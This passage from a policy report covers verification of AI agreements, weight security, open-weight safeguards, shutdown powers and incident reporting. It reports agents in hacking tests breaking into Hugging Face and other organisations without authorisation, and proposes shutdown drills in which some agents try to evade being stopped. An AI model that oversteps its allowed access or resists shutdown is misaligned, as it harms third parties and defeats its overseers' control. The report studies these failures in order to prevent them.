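4. When a member of the public uses the model, it again runs in protected hardware, which compares its fingerprint with the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the user's software can check.

Keeping the test secret from the developer also protects later audits from contamination.

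The prototype ran steps 2 and 3 on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight. Schnabl and colleagues found that processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost with the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. Most of the difference came from running the model on a general-purpose processor, which cost about 22 times as much as the graphics chip. The protection itself roughly doubled the cost. Speed was the bigger problem, since the prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. A test that used a million tokens would cost $58, but it would take more than six days instead of about an hour and a half. Some graphics chips now have protected modes, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that using them could bring the extra cost down to about five times, but they left that version for future work.

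The procedure has not yet been shown to work for frontier models. At 16 bits per weight, the 405-billion-parameter model discussed earlier fills 810 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least eleven of them, and when Schnabl and colleagues wrote, the protected mode did not work across several chips. Newer hardware may remove that limit, but the procedure would still have to be demonstrated at that size. Step 4 also needs a trial on a real service with many users. The measurements cover running tests, which a company does occasionally, but in Step 4 the overhead of protected hardware would apply to every answer.

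One workaround is to test a compressed copy and deploy the full model. The hardware can prove that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the full model scored 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. A regulator would need separate evidence that compression leaves the model's dangerous abilities unchanged.

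A matching fingerprint proves only that the weights are the same. Products also include filters, hidden instructions and tools, and a company could change any of these after the audit unless the signed statement covers them too. The fingerprint doesn't show how the developer trained the model either. Everyone also has to trust the maker of the protected hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in that hardware.

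Running the audit separately on hardware from several makers reduces the risk of a forged result but increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each maker's hardware has an independent 5% chance of a secret flaw. A forger has to break every machine, so using three makers instead of one cuts the chance of a forgery being possible from 5% to about 0.01%. But a thief who wants the weights needs only one flawed machine, and the chance of that rises from 5% to about 14%. The developer therefore has reason to want fewer machines and the public has reason to want more, and better engineering of this design cannot remove that conflict.

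### What rival states would need to check

Governments that wanted to limit AI development together would face the same conflict, with less trust and more at stake. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) quotes its request that the United States support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. He counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary, so the signatories were not requesting an immediate slowdown.

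Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. Verification can change this, because a company or country that can see what its rivals are doing can hold back on the condition that they do too.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, says inspectors must confirm that the computing a state declares complies with the rules and that no large amount goes undeclared. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It proposes six largely independent layers of checking: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national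 intelligence. The first three need substantial research before they can withstand a state determined to evade them. The other three could offer some assurance fairly soon, though nobody knows how much.

### Where a chip is

An agreement might require a state to keep its chips in declared data centres, and an export rule might require a buyer not to move them to another country. A chip can help to prove its own location. A trusted server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 km a second, a reply after *t* seconds means that the chip is at most

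*d* = 300,000 × *t* / 2 km

away. For a reply after 10 milliseconds, that is 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre all the way. A cheat could use a radio link, however, which is nearly as fast as light in a vacuum, so a cautious inspector should use 1,500 km.

A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away, but the same reply to a server in Seoul does not rule out Beijing, which is about 950 km away. Using more servers helps narrow down the chip's location, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Faster replies also help, and one within a millisecond puts the chip within 150 km of the server. In practice, the chip's signing time and indirect network routes lengthen the delay, which makes the distance limit looser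 than it needs to be.

The test can show that a chip is near, because a reply cannot travel faster than light. It cannot show that a chip is far away, because smuggling, a congested network or a deliberate delay could all explain a slow reply. A chip that never replies might be smuggled, broken or switched off. A slow or missing reply can therefore justify an inspection, but it does not prove a violation.

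The reply shows where the secret key is. If the owner can extract the key, a small device in Singapore can send the reply while the chip is in another country, so the method depends on how well the chip resists tampering. The reply also does not show who is using the chip. A customer abroad can rent a chip that never leaves its declared building, so inspectors also need to know what the chip is doing.

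### What a declared data centre is doing

A simple way to classify workloads is by their physical patterns. In conventional pre-training, thousands of chips exchange data constantly and work in step, whereas chips that answer customers' questions work more independently. Reinforcement learning blurs this difference because it involves so much text generation. A classifier developed on older training runs might therefore miss the newer kind, even if nobody was trying to disguise the workload.

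A stronger method is to make the operator declare each job and then check the declaration. During a training run, the operator saves checkpoints. An inspector picks some intervals between checkpoints at random, reruns them in a secure facility with the declared code and data, and checks whether the results match the saved checkpoints. If the operator has falsified 5% of the intervals, rerunning 60 of them will catch at least one falsified interval about 95% of the time. For a run with 10,000 intervals, that means repeating 0.6% of the work.

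The calculation assumes that a falsified interval always fails the check. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to pass such a rerun as an unsolved problem. Honest runs can also fail to match exactly, because small differences in the order of calculations change the last digits of the results. The inspector therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a cheat can try to stay within it.

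The inspector must also confirm that the declared jobs account for all the computing. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, running at half their peak speed for 90 days, performs about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If sensors can measure the total only to within 10%, the operator could hide 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP within the error. Over two such quarters, the hidden computing would be enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. How accurately power meters can measure computing is therefore a research question that directly affects what an agreement could forbid. Less accurate sensors would be enough for an agreement that banned only much larger runs.

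### Training that nobody declares

None of these methods finds a secret data centre. As calculated earlier, 8,000 H100 chips can reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw 5.6 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment might bring the total to about 10. Many ordinary factories use that much, so neither electricity records nor satellite images would necessarily reveal the site. A project a hundred times larger would be much harder to hide. Inspectors could also count chips as they leave the factory and check where they end up, but chips sold before the counting began would be missing from the register.

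Insiders may be the best source of information. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that somebody does is 87%, compared with 18% if only 20 people know. But a government would choose loyal people and threaten them, so their decisions would not be independent. For this reason, Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear. Their paper also discusses how to protect whistleblowers from a state trying to silence them.

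### Surveillance, secrecy and feasibility

A government could use chip monitoring against its own citizens. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit verification to very large concentrations of chips, have both sides vet every device, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action, such as disabling chips remotely. These limits are reasonable, but a later government could lower the size threshold. The protection would be stronger if smaller customers' chips had no monitoring features, because extending the scheme would then require replacing hardware.

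A device that intercepts traffic between chips also raises a secrecy objection, because it captures parts of the model. The proposed solution is to analyse the data in a small computing cluster that both sides guard, and release only a verdict on whether the declaration is true. Each verdict would reveal very little, but inspectors who could ask unlimited questions might piece together a good deal. Rival states also have to trust the chips in the cluster. China has little reason to rely on security features designed by an American company, and Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges for checks built into chips. External devices that both sides have vetted may therefore be easier to agree on.

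Much of this equipment does not exist yet, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal solutions are not yet feasible. They argue that, given enough political will, physical inspections of data centres and other kinds of access can often replace the missing technology. This is probably right for declared sites, where an inspector can count chips and read serial numbers. But inspectors with wide access also see more secrets, so a state that relies on inspections because the technology isn't ready will need more trust from its rivals, who may have very little.

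Researchers can test some of this without waiting for a treaty. One team could run declared jobs on a real cluster and try to hide a training run among them, while another team tried to find it using only the proposed sensors and reruns. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and adversarial testing of this kind. Negotiators could use the results to estimate the smallest training run that inspectors could reliably detect, and therefore the lowest limit worth writing into an agreement.

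## Questions about protecting, correcting and monitoring released systems

A limit on who may train a powerful model achieves little if a thief can copy a finished one. The weights of the 405-billion-parameter model discussed earlier take up 810 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. A government therefore needs to know how well developers guard their models. It also needs to know whether anyone can stop a model that causes harm, and how officials would hear about the harm.

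### How secure is secure enough

In 2024, RAND published the best-known scale of security for model weights. It has five levels, each defined by the attackers that a company at that level can probably stop. These are amateurs at level 1, professional but opportunistic hackers at level 2, criminal syndicates and insiders at level 3, leading state agencies in their routine operations at level 4, and the same agencies in their top-priority operations at level 5. The lower levels require ordinary good practice in corporate security. The higher ones require companies to keep few copies of the weights, give few people access, and use hardware that keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs.

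Companies' own standards don't fit this scale neatly. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025, to stop most criminals and corporate spies but not the most capable state attackers. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the American elections of November 2026, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He suggests a law that would make companies fix this before they train more powerful models. His claim doesn't rest on a known theft, but the absence of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a company's weights, and the company would notice only one such theft in five. If it notices nothing, the chance falls only to about 26%.

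Many companies link security to what a model can do. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a series of capability "redlines", each of which triggers stronger security or other safeguards when a model crosses it. A common redline is the ability to guide a novice through a dangerous task. Linking security to capability avoids spending heavily on harmless models, but the timing is difficult. If stronger security takes two years to build and testers discover the ability only when the model is finished, the company has to lock the model away for two years or leave it poorly protected, so these commitments need a forecast of the ability as well as a test for it.

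Some security questions are ordinary engineering. A company can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold a model's weights. At a million bits a second, copying out 810 gigabytes of weights would take 75 days, long enough for guards to notice. But a service that writes a million tokens a second sends users about 4 megabytes of text a second, and a thief who could hide the weights in that much traffic would need less than two and a half days. Researchers could measure the smallest leak a monitor can reliably detect in realistic traffic, and regulators could then require a specific detection threshold instead of "appropriate" security.

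### What openness offers

Some developers publish their weights deliberately. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, stealing a closed model's weights gives a thief a lead of about a year at most over users of open models, and a dangerous ability in a closed model may soon be available to everyone.

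Openness has large benefits, including some for safety, because outsiders can examine every weight without asking the company. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Open weights also spread control over AI among more people and let users adapt a model to purposes its developer never considered. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to a supplier.

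Open weights can also protect a country from losing access to AI. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue in a white paper that Britain cannot realistically compete with the United States and China in building frontier models. They recommend running frontier AI locally to protect against a "foreign kill switch", meaning a supplier or government abroad that cuts off the service. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are released, which protects public services that depend on it but is a problem if the model is dangerous.

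Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They still consider it unclear how much risk open models add to that from closed ones. A trial could compare what people achieve with an open model, a closed model with its safeguards on, and the internet alone. The difference between the first two groups would be a closer measure of the effect of openness than any test of the open model alone.

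### Safeguards that survive modification

A filter that runs alongside a model protects the public only while the person running the model leaves the filter on. For open weights, a useful safeguard has to be part of the model itself and keep working after users retrain it. Casper and colleagues' catalogue, first published in 2025, lists 16 open problems in five groups, paraphrased here.

| Stage | Open problems |
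|---|---|
| Training data | How well filtering works for different kinds of harm; how to extend it to more languages, media and larger models; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
| Training methods | How to remove knowledge so that it stays removed; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model using harmful information it looks up |
| Tests of modified models | How to build a common benchmark; which modifications represent the worst case; which attacks and defences matter most; how to test thousands of models |
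| Staged release | Whether outsiders can reconstruct the withheld part of a model; how to make a divided model cheap and fast; whether locked hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing models | How to make a model's watermark survive modification; how to infer which model descends from which; how to prove cheaply how a developer trained a model |

The second group includes machine unlearning, in which developers try to remove knowledge from a trained model. Results so far are poor. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers test these methods, the best ones withstand only several hundred steps of retraining. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Yet the methods' designers often report that their models resist retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a developer's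 own test of its safeguard until somebody else has tried to break it.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, at least in some fields. Several studies found that filtering greatly reduced what a model knew about biological threats. One team's filter needed less than 1% of the compute that training took, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team's filtering had little effect on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole field of science or engineering, but does little about narrower topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering may also be unsuitable for hacking knowledge, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

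A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if it can look that information up. In one experiment, a model trained without material on biological threats could answer questions about them when researchers gave it a document containing the answers. Human experts are better than novices at finding and using such documents, and models trained on the material may have the same advantage over filtered ones, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large models. A study could give a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same search tools and the same long task. If the filtered model did nearly as well, filtering would offer much less protection than the written tests suggest.

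An attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a safeguard that resists thousands of steps of retraining. If better research raised the cost to $5,000, that would deter many casual users but hardly hinder a state. The public would also be protected only until one person paid that amount and published the altered model, since everyone else could then get it for free. Casper and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether tamper resistance can become a meaningful barrier to misuse.

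Developers report little work on most of these problems. Casper and colleagues examined the documents published with ten of the most downloaded open-weight language and multimodal model families of 2025. The documents for six families mentioned filtering or curating data for safety, and only those for gpt-oss reported tests of what happens after harmful retraining. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or methods of tracing the model. Developers may do more than they report, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating these counts as a scorecard.

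Staged release could give a developer time to discover problems before publishing the whole model. One version keeps part of the model on the developer's servers while the rest runs on the user's machine. But attackers can easily reconstruct the withheld part if it is small, and nobody knows how much a developer must withhold to prevent this. Another version lets users run an encrypted model, but existing methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than a 405-billion-parameter model has.

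Tracing which models descend from which is difficult at scale. Current methods compare models in pairs, and 10,000 models form about 50 million pairs. A test that wrongly reported a relationship in only 0.1% of unrelated pairs would produce about 50,000 false matches. That error rate may be acceptable for research on how models spread, but a court deciding who built a harmful model would need a much more accurate test.

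### Stopping a model already in use

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can respond to a problem in several ways. The last column of the table is a judgement about what each response would miss.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a user's account | Misuse by one person | The same person with a new account or another model |
| Tighten filters or remove a tool | One kind of misuse by all users | Harm that the company did not anticipate |
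| Return to an earlier version | A fault introduced by an update | Faults that both versions share |
| Withdraw the model | Public use through the company | Copies running inside the company |
| Shut down every copy | Everything the company controls | Stolen or published copies, and tasks that agents left half finished |

OpenAI used the third of these steps in 2025, when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an April update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote.

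Politicians have concentrated on complete shutdown, or the "kill switch". The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, called the kill switch a metaphor rather than a proven engineering solution in a report of 23 September 2026, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. The institute says scientists still have to establish whether anyone can safely shut down deployed systems, and what evidence would show that such a safeguard works.

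Part of that evidence could come from drills. A developer might start a known number of agents across several data centres, then ask a team that does not know where they are to stop them all. The drill would measure how long the last agent kept running, whether the team missed any, and what the agents left unfinished, since an interrupted payment or a half-installed software update can itself cause harm. A few trials should include agents instructed to evade the shutdown procedure, because a drill with cooperative agents would not show that it works against agents that try to keep running. On 18 November, California's governor released proposals by the state's expert panel that would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut them down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Nobody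 has yet settled what such a demonstration should include.

Speed creates another difficulty. The Open University compares one solution to the circuit breakers of financial markets, which freeze trading when prices move abnormally, but cautions that it may not be possible to detect abnormal behaviour in an AI system. An automatic breaker also has to be right nearly all the time. If it checks a service every minute and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, it will wrongly stop the service about five times a year. That might be tolerable for a tool that drafts advertisements, but hardly for one that directs ambulances. Leaving the decision to a person reduces false stops but takes longer. The Turing Institute's report, as quoted in NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years*, says that control is meaningful only if decision-makers can reliably assess the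 evidence, challenge the options and enforce an alternative. An official who has thirty seconds to decide whether to stop a system can do very little of this.

Who may order a shutdown is mostly a legal question, and governments have answered it differently. California's panel wants the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain its system. In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar emergency power in September because the government had no clear authority to direct a shutdown. The government rejected the idea, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent misuse elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026). Two months later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee,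 listed the lack of a power to halt deployment among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants a new regulator that could pause risky training, prohibit deployment and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

A British order could stop a model being offered in Britain or run in a British data centre, which may be where the harm is. The government is right, though, that such an order has little force over a model running in Virginia. California has more leverage because some of the largest developers are based there. A government without a specific power may also misuse a general one. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian news report on an American bill, quotes Congressman Ted Lieu's complaint that the Commerce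 Department had "awkwardly" resorted to an export law to delay the release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. His bill would have companies plan responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown.

None of these proposals includes much about the services that depend on a withdrawn model. If a thousand companies have built products on it, a shutdown stops all of them at once, and their customers may not know which model they were using. Going back to an earlier version is less disruptive if the company has kept one and the products still work with it. Researchers could switch real services to a substitute model for a day and record what fails. A regulator would also want to know in advance which essential services share a model, because officials would be reluctant to order a shutdown that would, for example, close half the country's pharmacies.

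### The Hugging Face incident

The power to shut down a model is useful only once someone knows that something is wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

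The victim knew of the attack before OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it ended. During that week, a kill switch would have been useless because nobody knew which system to switch off.

A faster reporting deadline would have changed less than one might expect. Such deadlines can start only when the company learns of the incident. Counting from 20 July, California's current 15-day limit would have expired on 4 August, the 72-hour limit in New York's coming law on 23 July, and the 48-hour limit that California's panel proposes on 22 July. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says OpenAI disclosed the incident in July, so it met the 15-day deadline without being forced to, assuming the law covered the incident.

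Two other duties might have helped more. If Hugging Face had been required to report the incident to a public body on 16 July, and that body had known which developers were running hacking tests that week, it could have asked them to check their logs. This could have saved up to four days. A duty to look for incidents, as well as report them, might have given warning months earlier. Anthropic reviewed its own tests only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found that its models had compromised three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. According to Mondaq, the models had reached the internet because Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other about the setup. If someone had noticed this mistake in April and told other companies about it, those companies could have checked for similar weaknesses before July.

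The British government's AI Security Institute had the same problem. Its *Incident Report* discloses that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking test. Agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Under a 48-hour rule, a warning to all testing teams could have reached the institute six days before its team noticed the transfers. Whether the warning would have prevented anything depends on when the agents began.

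### What to report, and how to count it

These cases suggest that an incident report should identify the exact model and specify whether the public could use it, because the Hugging Face attack came from internal testing. The report should list the tools and internet access the model had, the safeguards that failed, and the organisations affected. It should also record separately when the incident began, when someone noticed it, when the company contained it and when the company told those affected. The delay between the start of the incident and someone noticing it measures how well the company monitors its systems.

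Early reports will be incomplete. OpenAI, for example, later added that its models had used "publicly exposed credentials" on other services. A short first notice followed by a fuller report some weeks later would therefore work better than a single deadline. Reports should also cover near misses, as the Commons committee recommends, because an agent that finds a way out but doesn't use it reveals the same weakness as one that escapes.

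But companies have reason to be cautious about reporting. In the week that California's panel published its proposals, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. A company that expects every admission to be used against it in court may look less hard for near misses. Aviation authorities give limited protection to pilots who report their own mistakes, and a similar rule for AI could protect companies' reports without excusing the harm itself. Someone must also receive the reports. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September, says OpenAI wanted to report incidents to the American federal government and offered to propose a mechanism. It puts the budget of the American testing agency at $10 million a year, against about £66 million for its British counterpart.

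Without mandatory reports, researchers have relied largely on databases compiled from news stories, which miss most of what happens inside companies. An incident gets into the news only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI was involved and makes it public, and a journalist then thinks it worth covering. The losses at these four stages multiply. To use invented figures, if a fifth of the incidents that reached the third stage were made public, and half passed each of the other stages, the database would contain 2.5% of all incidents. Trends are unreliable too, since growing interest among journalists can double the count on its own.

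Ecologists estimate animal populations they cannot count in full by comparing two samples, and the same method could help here. If two independent lists contain *a* and *b* incidents, with *m* on both, the total is about

*ab*/*m*.

Two lists of 200 and 150 incidents, with 30 in common, give an estimated total of about 1,000, although together they contain only 320. If both lists draw on the same newspapers, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Confidential company reports would make a better second list. Everyone would also have to count incidents the same way. The governor's announcement, as printed in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests, but the attack by 700 agents could count as one incident or as many.

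### Measuring use and automated research

Incident counts mean little without data on how much people use AI. If errors in medical advice doubled, the models could have become worse, or twice as many patients could be asking for advice. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* says that there is a lack of reliable data on how and why different sectors use advanced AI, and to what effect. Companies that host models have much of this information and could publish totals by sector without revealing anybody's conversations. For open-weight models, even total use is hard to measure, because one download may serve a whole company and another may never be opened. Surveys of businesses would help, especially if they covered which model each essential task depends on. Regulators could also use the answers to see what a shutdown would interrupt.

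Governments know still less about how far AI companies are using AI to build its successors. If this sharply accelerated progress, a government might have months to prepare for abilities that it had expected to take years. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, list five kinds of information that would help:

- the science behind general progress in AI
- how well AI performs particular research tasks
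- how far each company has automated its research
- how each company manages the risks, and what incidents have occurred
- what values and principles each company trains its models to follow

Companies disclose most of this voluntarily and only in part, or not at all. Fist and colleagues recommend that companies voluntarily publish the scientific information and that Congress require disclosure only about risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections and models' intended behaviour. They argue that most leading companies already know one another's general technical trends, so publishing them would reveal little to competitors.

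Some proposals go further. California's panel would make developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development and would let the state cap the practice. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports on the catastrophic risks of using models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced there in June 2026, would cover certain internal models that can substantially speed up AI research unprompted.

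Compute is a convenient measure because companies already record it, but it may say little about speed. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research work *k* times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their old pace. If the steps have to follow one another, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Making the AI ten times faster again raises this only to 4.8, because the human work then takes up nearly all the time. But extending the original AI to 95% of the work raises it to 6.9. A regulator who saw only the compute figure could miss this more important change, since the last few tasks to be automated may need very little compute.

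A better report would therefore list the steps that still need people and the time each takes. A company could record this for a random sample of its research projects every quarter, and outside evaluators could check some of the records. The company would probably consider the list of steps a trade secret, so the regulator might have to keep it confidential and publish only the overall factor.

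## Ranking the questions

Several research groups could spend years just on finding hidden training runs, on making safeguards that survive retraining, or on measuring how far AI has automated AI research. No funder can pay for all the research at once, but most catalogues leave readers to decide which questions come first. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Expert Survey* that none of the main overviews of the field, including the one by Reuel and colleagues, tries to rank its research directions.

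### How the criteria change the order

People who rank questions mostly use a mix of five criteria. Importance is how much harm an answer would prevent, and tractability is how much progress a given sum of money would buy. Neglect is how little work other people are already doing on the question. Urgency depends on when somebody needs the answer. Cost covers money, skilled staff and the effort of coordinating them.

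Suppose an answer to question A would prevent ten times as much harm as an answer to question B. A ranks first on importance alone. If A costs fifty times as much to answer, B gives five times the benefit per dollar and ranks higher. If twenty teams are already working on B and none on A, one more team probably adds little to B, and A may rank first again. But if A takes three years to answer and the regulator has to decide next spring, the answer will come too late for that decision.

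Neglect is the hardest criterion to interpret, since a field may have no researchers either because everyone has overlooked it or because those who looked into it gave up.

### The IAPS survey

O'Brien and colleagues ranked technical research areas by importance and tractability for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate areas from a list of 105 adapted from existing catalogues. Fifty-three people (about 10%) responded and made 546 assessments, or roughly ten per person and five per area.

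Respondents rated two claims about each area from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million of extra, targeted investment over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

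| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
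| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Tractability makes a big difference to the order. Access control and interface hardening, which concerns who and what can reach a model, ties for third on importance alone but falls to 44th on promise because of its low tractability.

The scores depend on the definitions as well as the experts' views. Research that might prevent a few hundred deaths and research that might prevent a million can both earn a 5 for importance, because respondents rated how strongly they agreed with the claim, not how much harm the research would prevent. For the same reason, a promise score of 20 doesn't mean an area is twice as valuable as one with a score of 10. The importance scale also leaves out harm that the research itself might do. One respondent worried that work on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, could help developers make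 models more capable and so cancel out the safety benefit.

### Important areas that need more money or time

O'Brien and colleagues also picked out areas that scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability. They conclude that these probably need larger programmes lasting several years. They count eight such areas in their summary but list nine in their table.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
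|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain and the development process | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing, which protects a model while it runs | 4.57 | 3.43 |
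| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones safely | 4.00 | 3.22 |

Most of these are security problems, and many are expensive to solve. A team with $10 million and two years can write a new test of hacking ability, but it can't redesign the hardware in the world's data centres.

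However, the table is weaker evidence against small grants than it looks. A rating of 3 is neutral, and only two of the nine areas average below that. On the whole, the raters neither agreed nor disagreed that $10 million would bring significant progress. Research on how language models reason is even on the survey's list of the 15 most promising areas. O'Brien and colleagues say every area on that list averaged at least 4 on both scales, but this one scored 3.50 for tractability, and another on the list, safety when agents interact, scored 3.86. Applying the stated rule would replace both with two other areas, one on transparency and communication protocols and one on aligning AI with a plurality of values.

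### How firm first place is

Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had answered 4, its importance would have averaged 4.67 and its promise score would have been 4.67 × 4.25 = 19.83, putting it third. If that person had answered 3, the area would have come sixth.

Even the area with the most raters has an uncertain rank. Sixteen people rated research on detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities, which came sixth with a score of 18.59, and they agreed unusually closely. If they were a random sample of experts and their ratings for importance and tractability varied independently, the 95% confidence interval for that score would run from about 17 to 20, which includes the scores of nearly all the areas ranked fourth to fifteenth. Most areas had far fewer raters and would have wider intervals, so a funder should not use the scores to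 choose between two areas in the top 15.

Respondents also rated different areas, because each chose the broad categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them. A generous group could therefore raise its whole category in the ranking, and a harsh group could lower it. Only three people rated each of the areas on the general theory of deep learning, and they were probably the same three, so a finding that theory deserves low priority may rest on very few opinions. Asking everyone to rate a few of the same areas would have shown which groups were more generous.

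Many respondents were probably judging their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area. These researchers know the obstacles, but they may also have chosen their field because they think it important, and they benefit if funders agree. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much this affected the ratings. One headline result, that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both scales, is what one would expect of people rating work they had chosen to do.

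The researchers who answered this long survey about AI risk may also differ from the nine in ten who didn't. Of the 43 respondents who gave details about themselves, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and three (7%) in public policy. Only one of the 43 worked for a government.

The ranking also leaves out much of what a policymaker might want to compare. O'Brien and colleagues excluded governance and social questions, so the survey cannot show whether $10 million would do more good if spent on inspectors than on better tests. They then dropped 29 of the 105 areas, including every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, because too few people had rated them. Auditing was among those dropped, so its absence from the ranking does not mean that experts think it unimportant.

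Some of the broader patterns are more reliable than the individual rankings. Nine people rated oversight of AI agents, and they largely agreed that it was both important and tractable. Fourteen or more rated evaluation methods, with a similar result. These are safer choices for a small funder than the top-ranked area, although respondents could have favored their own fields here too.

### When the most important is not the best value

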